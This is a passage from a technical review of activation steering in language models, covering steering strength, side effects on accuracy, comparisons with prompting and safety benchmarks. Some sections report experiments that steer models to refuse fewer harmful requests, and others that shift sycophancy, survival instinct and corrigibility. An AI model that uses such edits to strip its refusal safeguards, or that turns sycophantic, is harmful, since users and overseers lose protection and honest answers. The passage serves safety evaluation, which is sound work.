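If the edit applies at every token position, the model's output probabilities approach fixed values as steering strength increases, and these values depend only on v, not on the prompt. The loss therefore levels off. In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, the loss would keep rising.

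### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, from six families: a tiny one-layer GPT, three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and three of Qwen 3. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. The positive examples were 500 texts about each concept, generated by Gemma 3 12B. The negative examples were either texts expressing the opposite or texts that the model under test generated from an empty prompt.

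The single-token plots show the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. When middle or late layers were steered, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Most of the tokens were also related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. When early layers were steered, the tokens that rose were less often related to it. The tokens that were most likely at high strengths had the most extreme M only when the edit was in the last layer, which makes sense because that layer is the most similar to the simplified model. The plots include only the tokens that are most likely at the highest strength, so they provide little evidence about the many others that the theorem also covers.

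Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the presence of a concept by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and using a judge model to classify whether each answer expressed the concept. Most curves of concept presence against strength were S-shaped. They were cleaner for joy than for lying, and more erratic in early layers and in Llama 2. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely token and the text became incoherent.

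Another deviation came from the judge. As steering towards evil got stronger in Gemma 3 1B, the score rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from answers with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of this early rise. The original instruction let the judge count any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score on these curves doesn't mean the text was usable.

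The loss followed the most consistent pattern. On a million tokens of web text, it rose in every model as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths.

### Does steering always lower performance?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if a model already predicts its training data perfectly, any edit that changes those predictions must increase its loss on that data. This result is narrower than their conclusion that steering necessarily degrades a model's overall performance.

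A real model makes errors, and an edit can correct some of them. Without the assumption of perfect training, the change in loss has an extra term for small α:

(average M under the model − average M in the data) × α

Suppose the true frequencies in the example are 0.15 for "delighted", 0.2 for "happy", 0.4 for "tired" and 0.25 for "sad", while the model still predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The average M is 0.25 in the data but 0.1 under the model, so steering towards joy with strength α changes the loss by about −0.15α + 0.445α². Because the model gives "delighted" slightly too little probability and "sad" slightly too much, weak steering towards joy now improves the predictions. The improvement is largest near a strength of 0.17 and disappears above about 0.3.

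Loss on training text is also different from accuracy on a benchmark, which depends only on whether the model chooses the right answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while steering with a vector for evil, and found that accuracy fell as the strength increased. This result covers only one concept, which few people would expect to improve accuracy.

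Some benchmark scores rose in an experiment by Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*. Their method rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. They first compute a refusal direction in every layer and choose the one most similar to the rest. This direction and the main axis of variation among all the layers' directions define a plane. Let b₁ and b₂ be vectors of length one at right angles in that plane, and let k be the length of the part of h that lies in it. The edit replaces this part with

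k(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The angle θ takes the place of α, and the length of h stays the same. In the version they used for the benchmarks, the edit applies only to activations that point towards refusal rather than away from it.

Vu and Nguyen tried 36 angles in six models from 2024, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At each angle, they ran short versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematics problems. Scores mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered model and were often higher. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on all six benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to another feature in the same plane.

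These gains are weak evidence that steering improves a model. Each short benchmark has only 100 questions, so one question is worth a full point, and with 36 angles some scores would exceed the baseline by chance. The edit also differs from the one in the theorem. Adding a vector moves h within the plane that contains h and the steering vector. When Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in that plane, scores dropped sharply at most angles, but not near 90 degrees.

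The evidence supports the claim that strong steering by addition raises the loss on ordinary text. It has not been proven that steering *always* lowers performance for real models and real tasks.

### Relative strength

The value of α alone doesn't show how strong an edit is. Activations grow longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and their length also differs between models. The same αv can be a large change in an early layer and a small one in a late layer. Raj therefore reports a *relative strength*:

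η = (length of αv) / (average length of unsteered activations at that layer)

If αv has length 10, η is 0.5 in a layer where activations typically have length 20, and 0.05 where they typically have length 200. Raj set η to 0.2 to apply edits of equal relative size at seven depths in four models.

Relative strength predicted damage to general language modelling fairly well in Raj's experiments. Across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, its rank correlation with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text was 0.82, where 1 would mean that a larger relative strength always went with a larger increase. The correlation within each model was between 0.56 and 0.91. The overall correlation with lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was only 0.57, but Raj used 64 of these problems, so noise may explain part of the difference. Raj also chose strengths that kept the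 drop in accuracy on other benchmarks within a limit, so the results don't cover edits strong enough to break the model.

Two vectors with the same η can change the output by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched their vectors by KL divergence instead of length.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector αv to an activation h changes both the direction and the length of h. The relative strength of the edit, η, is here the length of αv divided by the length of this particular h. If v is at right angles to h, the edit turns h towards v by an angle of arctan η and multiplies its length by √(1 + η²).

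| η | Turn towards v | Cosine with v | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11° | 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 12% |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 41% |
| 5 | 79° | 0.98 | 410% |

Weak edits mostly rotate the activation. As the steering strength η increases, the angle of rotation approaches 90 degrees, and further increases almost entirely lengthen the activation. Methods such as Vu and Nguyen's keep the length fixed, on the theory that direction carries the information and changing the length only does harm.

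*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, June 2026) tested both parts of this theory on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data sets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

They trained linear probes on the original activations, on the same activations scaled to length one, and on the length alone to find out whether the information is in the direction or the length. Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes reached 92.5% on the original activations, 92.4% on the scaled ones and 53.4% on length alone. Across all models and data sets, the probes on length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. At least for these concepts, the information that a linear probe can detect is in the direction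 of the activations.

Next, they steered the models with separate settings for direction and length:

h′ = β × (length of h) × (γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here s is the steering vector and w is the part of h at right angles to s, both scaled to length one. The setting γ is the cosine between the edited activation and s, and β multiplies the activation's original length. For an activation at right angles to s, a γ of 0.7 gives the same direction as adding a vector along s about as long as the activation.

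The table compares edits that leave the length unchanged (β = 1) with edits that increase it by 20% (β = 1.2). The results are averages over models and data sets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity ratio of 8 means the steered model gives the actual next token a probability eight times lower, on a geometric average. The target score is the change, in percentage points, in truthfulness, positive sentiment or freedom from toxicity.

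| γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Target score, β = 1 | Target score, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Turning the activation further raised the target score at first, then lowered it. Increasing the steering strength from 0.3 to 0.5 added about one point to the target score and roughly quadrupled the perplexity ratio. At 0.7, the target score was lower than at 0.3.

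Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that an activation's direction controls the concept and its length controls stability, so keeping the length fixed is not always best. Their results support this for strong edits, but the largest improvement from a longer activation was a drop in the perplexity ratio from 152 to 84, and a model with either ratio is unlikely to be useful. At the milder settings of γ = 0.1 and 0.3, length made almost no difference to perplexity. The 70-billion-parameter model was even more sensitive to strong edits, with ratios of 453 and 282 at γ = 0.7.

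They also compared two methods that turn each activation to the same γ. The first keeps the activation's length, and the second adds the multiple of s needed to reach γ and lets the length grow. The methods performed similarly at low γ. At high γ, the second had much lower perplexity and usually higher accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, with a comparable average target score.

Another pair of methods performed almost equally well at every strength, even though one leaves activations with extra length. Both add the same αs to every token's activation, but one then restores the original length, so the results have the same directions and differ only in length. The benefit of extra length therefore seems to depend on how far the edit turns each token. Adding the same αs turns some tokens much further than others, whereas a fixed γ brings every token to the same angle.

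Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length reflects how much information it can hold, so unless the activation grows, a strong concept leaves less room for the rest of the context. A simpler explanation is normalisation. In a model that normalises only the input to each layer, the length of the edited activation doesn't affect the next layer's output. The layer then adds that output to the activation, and the longer the activation is, the less its direction changes. A longer activation may therefore limit how much later layers can disturb the result when they respond to an unusual input. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. All the steering was also done three quarters of the way through each model, and the balance between direction and length could be different in earlier layers, which have more layers after them.

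## What steering costs in accuracy on other tasks

The accuracy a model loses on other tasks, such as exam questions or arithmetic, depends on the strength of the steering. A reported loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the steering changed the target concept.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that picks features from a sparse autoencoder and changes their values. They tried to elicit 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, from two Llama models as the models reasoned through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A judge model scored how well each answer showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 5.

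| Method | Behaviour, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Behaviour, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both together | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points in the 8B model and 12 in the 70B model, while prompting did not lower it. But prompting also changed the behaviour much less, and in the 70B model hardly at all, so these figures don't show which method lowers accuracy less for the same change in behaviour. One comparison in the table avoids this problem, because in the 8B model, prompting and Auto Steer together gave both a higher behaviour score and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

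### Comparing at equal target effect

It is fairer to compare the methods' accuracy losses at strengths that change the target score by the same amount. Suppose method A, at its usual strength, raises the target score by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while method B raises the target score by 20 and lowers accuracy by 6. Side effects can grow faster than the target effect, so doubling the strength of A might raise the target score by 20 but lower accuracy by 8. In that case, B is better for anyone who needs a 20-point change.

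Dividing the loss in accuracy by the effect on the target doesn't solve the problem. At the usual strengths, the ratios are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, which again favours A, but only because the researcher ran A more weakly. Running A and B at the same relative strength doesn't help either, because it doesn't equalise their effects on the target.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used equal effect to find out whether steering costs more in quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. They first measured how the target changes with steering strength in the full-precision model and set a level, usually half of the largest change. For each version of the model they then found the strength α* that reaches this level and computed

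cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

Bhandari and Wade measured accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Steering sentiment lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points in the full-precision versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 8-bit versions lost 1.0 point less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 more. This difference is negligible by the threshold of 3 points that Bhandari and Wade had set beforehand. For the 4-bit versions, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 more, which is too wide to show whether the difference is negligible. The absolute losses may be slightly understated, because the procedure switched to a weaker target level whenever the full-precision model lost 10 points or more, though most runs didn't need this.

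Comparing models' accuracy losses at equal steering effect is fair only if the models start from similar accuracy. Quantising Mistral to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from about 54% to 35% before any steering. Steering then seemed to reduce the 4-bit version's accuracy by 8 points less than the full-precision version's, but the 4-bit version had fewer correct answers to begin with.

The method also fails where the model stops producing usable text. Bhandari and Wade steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning. They could shorten it by at most 12 to 30%, depending on the model, before the models returned empty answers. Very strong steering towards longer reasoning also made the output unusable. When no answer finished properly, they recorded a length of zero, and in three models this zero counted as the largest effect. The strengths meant to give equal effects were therefore close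 to the point where the output became unusable. The measured accuracy loss averaged 53 points where at least 30% of the answers at neighbouring strengths failed, and 8 points where fewer than 5% did. Bhandari and Wade then excluded all strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed. In the full-precision runs that still met their criteria, lengthening the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.3 points.

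### Fixing the cost instead

Raj turned the comparison round by setting a limit on lost accuracy and looking for the largest change in behaviour within it. The experiment used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered towards and away from each one, which makes 56 cases. The procedure had three steps:

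1. *Choose the layer.* Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The layer with the largest combined change in both directions won. Accuracy played no part in this choice.
2. *Choose the strength.* At that layer, Raj measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Among the strengths that stayed within a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on all three, Raj kept the one that changed the behaviour most. If none was acceptable, the strength was zero.
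3. *Freeze and retest.* Raj ran the chosen setting on new questions without adjusting anything. It passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the same limit.

The changes in behaviour carried over almost completely to the retest, but accuracy carried over less reliably. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain in behaviour was nearly the same in the retest as during selection, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945.

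| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with a non-zero strength | Passed both tests | Share of non-zero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed on accuracy. At the 3-point limit, 11 settings failed on accuracy and 7 on behaviour, including 3 that failed on both. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at the 1-point limit, while none of Llama 2's three did. But at the 3-point limit, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, with 8 of 14.

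These pass rates are for the layers where steering changes behaviour most. Raj chose those layers without considering accuracy, so steering at a different layer might have changed behaviour slightly less, with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

### Why the 1-point limit fails most often

Much of the failure at the 1-point limit is probably due to statistical uncertainty. Raj's limit applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, not to the measured change, so an edit passes only if the data make a loss of more than 1 point unlikely.

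Suppose an edit does no harm overall, but turns 2% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(0.04 / 1500) ≈ 0.0052

or about half a percentage point. The lower end of the interval lies about twice that far below the measured change, so it is 1 point lower. To pass the 1-point limit, this harmless edit must show no measured loss at all, which happens about half the time. It has to do so on three benchmarks, and if their errors were independent, it would pass all three only one time in eight. Under the 3-point limit, the same edit could show a loss of 2 points on every benchmark and still pass.

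Selection adds to the problem because some strengths meet a tight limit on the first set of questions partly through luck that doesn't carry over to new questions. Raj also warns that the low pass rate may reflect cautious confidence bounds as well as real losses. The 37.5% pass rate is therefore poor evidence that most of these edits lower accuracy by more than a point, but it does show that confirming such a small loss takes more than 1,500 questions per benchmark.

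### Losses that the benchmarks missed

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on tasks that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Because the sample of problems was small, only 14 of the 56 individual results were clear decreases, but the average drop far exceeds the limit for the other benchmarks. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%.

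Arithmetic may lose more accuracy partly because the edit acts repeatedly. On GSM8K the model writes out its reasoning, and the edit acts again at each new token, so errors can build up. The model answers an MMLU question in a single forward pass, so steering only the last token position changes the computation once. Bhandari and Wade found that this left MMLU accuracy flat at every strength, but steering all positions lowered it from 80% to 36%.

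Raj also started steering where the answer begins, so the multiple-choice tests probably involved much less steering than GSM8K. Steering still affected multiple-choice scores, since MMLU was often the benchmark that limited the steering strength for Llama 3.1. But these scores seem a poor guide to how steering affects long answers.

The same applies to the target, because Raj chose each setting based on the model's preference between two given answers. In a further test, the models wrote free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4.

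| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, perhaps because any disturbance makes a model more likely to get facts wrong. The table also leaves out some of the worst failures. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

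Side effects are hard to predict from the geometry of the vectors without running such tests. Raj steered with each behaviour's vector, measured the other six behaviours, and compared the shifts with the cosine between the two vectors. Over 1,176 measurements at equal relative strength, the rank correlation was only 0.290. When the signs were ignored, it was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. A positive cosine makes a shift in the same direction somewhat more likely, but a large cosine doesn't mean a large shift. The size of the shift depended more on depth, averaging 0.036 at 42% of the way through the models and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

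### Activation steering against prompting

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, since it needs no access to activations. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

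3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Prompting averaged 0.894. The best activation method, which trains a single direction on examples, reached 0.543. Difference in means had 0.239, and SAE features had 0.165. For every activation method, raising the strength steadily lowered the relevance of the answers.

In November 2025, Bas and Novak found a similar gap in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with difference-in-means vectors at layer 15, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44 under steering, and 79 and 82 for two prompted models.

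Steering worked better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

The averages for coherence and relevance cover all trials, including those at the largest strengths, where both scores came close to zero. Expression of the target rose at first and then fell, so the strongest edits were worse on all three measures. A well-chosen strength would probably lose less than the gap between 49 and 88. The study covers only one model and one layer.

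Trained methods caught up with prompting on the AxBench score in 2026. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAS, a trained network that reads a description of a concept and moves each token's activation in three small steps. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.091.

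In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained interventions to imitate this pattern. One version, A-PSR, acts in every layer and sets the strength for each token separately. Their best versions compared well with prompting on AxBench.

A steering method can score high on AxBench and still reduce accuracy on other tasks. The benchmark doesn't test knowledge, mathematics or safety, and its harmonic mean combines the target effect with the side effects. A fluent, relevant answer scores 0 if it omits the concept, while a fluent answer that expresses the concept clearly but is barely relevant scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A method can therefore raise its score a lot by inserting the concept more often, even if its answers become less relevant to the question.

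### Nineteen activation methods and eleven side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) measures the target effect of steering separately from its side effects. Of the 15 metrics in its evaluation suite, SteerScope, one measures expression of the concept, eleven measure side effects, and three cover how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The researchers tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 activation methods, two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning. They ran each adjustable method at many strengths to get a curve of side effects against target effect, so readers can compare the side effects of these methods at the same target effect.

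In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, concept expression and side effects generally increased together. Trained interventions mostly had a better tradeoff between the two than interventions computed directly, such as difference in means.

Some activation methods achieved effects that the prompts didn't, so prompting isn't better for every purpose. In a test on 50 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But A-PSR also reduced relevance more, by 0.48 compared with 0.11.

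Weak steering sometimes improved scores on other tasks. When the researchers reversed the sign of the edit in Gemma-2-2B, some of the gains on MMLU disappeared or became losses. Those gains therefore came from the direction of the edit, not from a general benefit of small disturbances.

### How the side effects become one score

Comparing curves requires a single number for side effects. For each metric, SteerScope expresses the loss as a share of the metric's range:

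d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. Each d is an average over concepts, and the combined score is the plain average of the eleven d values. The eleven metrics are relevance, fluency, strict instruction following, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. At the steering strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR had a combined score of 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, which means it lost an average of 11% and 12% of each metric's range, respectively.

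An average can hide a serious loss. The drop of 0.48 in relevance is 24% of that metric's range, but it adds only 0.24/11, or about 0.02, to the combined score. Even if steering destroyed an ability, the score would rise by at most 0.09. Gains also cancel losses. A steered model that refused every request would improve on harmful requests and get worse on harmless ones, so the average might barely change.

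The choice of range also matters, because complete failure lowers accuracy less on the truthfulness test than on the mathematics test. The truthfulness test offers two answers to each question, so a model that only guesses would still get about half the questions right. A model that can no longer do mathematics would get almost none of the mathematics questions right.

To check how much the main result depends on such choices, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics. They counted how often no other setting had both a stronger target effect and a lower combined score than prompting. When all sets of weights were equally likely, this was true in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it was true in 89% and 92%. This check also covers the choice of ranges, because rescaling a metric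 has the same effect as changing its weight.

How the activation methods rank against each other is less certain, because different metrics ranked them differently, especially in the smaller model. Refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics in both models. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics might therefore choose a different method from someone who cares about refusals.

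### How far the result extends to other models

Both models come from one family, released in 2024, and single-layer methods always used layer 20. That is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger one. The choice of layer can change the results considerably. In the AxBench experiments of Wu and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20.

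It is hard to predict what would happen in larger models. Prompting's score on AxBench rose from 0.73 in the 2B model to 1.08 in the 9B model. But steering also did better in the larger model in the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy less in the 70B model than in the 8B one.

The comparison may also put FLAS at a disadvantage, because it was trained on 500 concepts in SteerScope. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of training concepts, FLAS did not outperform prompting on new concepts until it had between 1,900 and 5,500. The disadvantage is probably smaller in SteerScope, which tests methods on the concepts they were trained on.

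How much steering reduces relevance could also depend on the kind of concept. SteerScope takes its concepts from labels of SAE features and prompts the model to mention the concept even if it seems out of context. Expressing such a concept almost has to make the answer less relevant. Formality can fit nearly any answer, so changing it might reduce relevance much less.

The side effects of steering also depended on the language of the prompts. The researchers repeated part of the Gemma-2-2B test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the strengths they had chosen for English. With most methods, the model still expressed the concept about as strongly as in English. But relevance fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect, including prompting, and fluency fell further for 9 of them.

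## How steering one behaviour shifts related ones

A formality vector might leave a model's exam and arithmetic scores unchanged but make it more deferential, or less likely to tell users they are wrong. Tests of general ability can't detect such changes, so researchers have to steer one behaviour and measure related ones.

### A benchmark for side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, did this with five steering methods and three models from 2024: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their benchmark has 18 data sets (an earlier version had 17), which cover seven groups of behaviour:

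- *Refusal*: whether the model refuses harmful requests.
- *Bias*: whether it relies on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, and whether it agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups.
- *Hallucination*: whether it contradicts a text in the prompt, and whether it makes up facts.
- *Social behaviours*: sycophancy, favouring its maker's products, presenting itself as human-like, and befriending users to keep them talking.
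- *Reasoning*: multiple-choice questions at school and expert level.
- *Truthfulness*: whether it rejects common misconceptions, and whether it changes a user's meaning when rephrasing a statement.
- *Moral and political judgement*: which answer it picks in short moral dilemmas, and whether it agrees with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions.

Siu and colleagues steered the models to hallucinate less, show less bias, and refuse fewer harmful requests. Reducing refusal tests how easily this safeguard fails. They did not steer towards more refusal, because earlier work had shown that this makes models refuse everything.

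Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, start from a difference-in-means direction. DIM sets the component along that direction to zero (directional ablation), while ACE sets it to its average on the negative examples. The other three methods, contrastive activation addition, PCA and LAT, add a vector. PCA uses the main axis along which the example activations vary, and LAT uses the main axis of the differences between random pairs of those activations.

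For each method and target, Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength that most improved the target score on validation data. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Their main results therefore include only edits that barely change ordinary output.

### The entanglement score

A single number sums up the side effects of each edit. If yᵢ is the score on data set i, and n data sets lie outside the target's group, then

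entanglement = √( Σᵢ (yᵢ with steering − yᵢ without steering)² / n )

Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in untargeted scores. Suppose an edit changes four of these scores by −12, +4, +3 and 0 percentage points. The squares are 144, 16, 9 and 0, and their mean is 42.25. The entanglement is the square root of that mean, 6.5 points. The plain average is only −1.25 points because the gains cancel much of the loss. Squaring prevents this cancellation and gives large changes more weight.

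The measure also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Changes of +12, −4, −3 and 0 would give 6.5 points too. To separate the two, Siu and colleagues also split the sum of squares into harmful and beneficial parts. In the original example, the harmful part is 144/169, or 85%, although only one of the three changes was harmful.

Their results follow the same pattern. Of 990 changes in untargeted scores, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up about half of the total by number but 84.3% by squared size, so they were larger on average. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views because neither direction counts as better.

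| Measured behaviour | Refusal reduced | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

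### Which behaviours changed most

Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 points in every model. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76 points. Models that refused less also became more sycophantic and did more to keep users talking. The effect on bias and morality depended on the model. Reducing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements and much worse at moral dilemmas, but hardly changed Qwen on either.

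Political answers changed least predictably. When Siu and colleagues steered against contradicting the prompt, Gemma's answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right, although both models hallucinated less. Across models, steering against hallucination shifted answers by anywhere from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left. Siu and colleagues measured which of two opinions the model gave the higher probability, because the steered models often chose neither in their actual output. Under the main settings, this happened in 35% of Gemma's answers and 67% of Llama's, so users would see a smaller political shift than the one measured.

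Side effects also varied between methods with the same target. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against making up facts, PCA also made it contradict the prompt less, while contrastive activation addition made it contradict the prompt more. A fixed link inside Llama between the two kinds of hallucination can't by itself explain these opposite effects, so at least some of the difference must come from the vectors or how the methods apply them. The side effects didn't follow the meaning of the concepts either. Steering Llama towards more moral answers raised its morality score by up to 21 points, but two of the methods also made the model more biased.

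Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but didn't test it. If superposition were the only cause, we would expect small changes in nearly every behaviour. Instead, the changes are concentrated in social and moral behaviour, which fits that explanation poorly, although some of these tests may be more sensitive than others.

### How far to trust the comparison

The small change in reasoning scores is limited evidence that steering preserves reasoning, because the models answered each question with a single token. Raj's experiments showed that short multiple-choice tests can miss losses that appear when a model writes out its working. Siu and colleagues also tested the models on 180 questions about long documents, and no score changed by more than 6.1 points. But unsteered Llama got only 26% of these four-option questions right, about the same as guessing, so its score had little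 room to fall.

The results for social behaviours are noisy. Each test has about 110 prompts, so a single answer changes the score by nearly one percentage point. A judge model scored the answers, and its agreement with human raters in earlier work was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends.

The table's columns are also hard to compare because some edits worked better than others. DIM and ACE achieved more than half of the possible reduction in refusal in Llama and Qwen, whereas no method removed even 20% of the remaining bias. Some of the larger side effects in the refusal column may therefore come from stronger edits. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement, as Siu and colleagues do, doesn't correct for this. LAT scored very well on that ratio for bias in Qwen, even though it reduced bias only slightly.

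Steering strength could also explain the apparent asymmetry between reducing refusal, which changed hallucination by 3.2 points, and reducing hallucination, which changed refusal by only 0.8. But *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also describes asymmetric side effects between refusal, sycophancy and related behaviours, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If such asymmetries are real, the angle between two steering vectors can't fully predict side effects, because the angle is the same in both directions.

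The KL limit reduced the side effects. When Siu and colleagues removed it, the edits against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but their entanglement often more than doubled.

### Related behaviours under changed inputs

Steering can leave a related behaviour unchanged on ordinary prompts but alter it on unusual ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore divides selectivity, which it calls specificity, into three parts. *General specificity* measures how well steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* measures how well it preserves behaviours closely related to the target, and *robust specificity* measures how well it preserves those behaviours when the input is misleading or adversarial.

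One kind of steering aimed to stop needless refusals, such as a model refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A second kind aimed to stop unfaithful answers, in which a model ignores the text in its prompt and answers from memory.

| | Needless refusals | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous | follows the text when it contradicts the model's memory |
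| General specificity | fluency, MMLU and GSM8K | fluency, MMLU and GSM8K |
| Control specificity | still refuses harmful requests | still answers from memory when there is no text |
| Robust specificity | still refuses harmful requests with adversarial wording | still answers from memory when the text is irrelevant |

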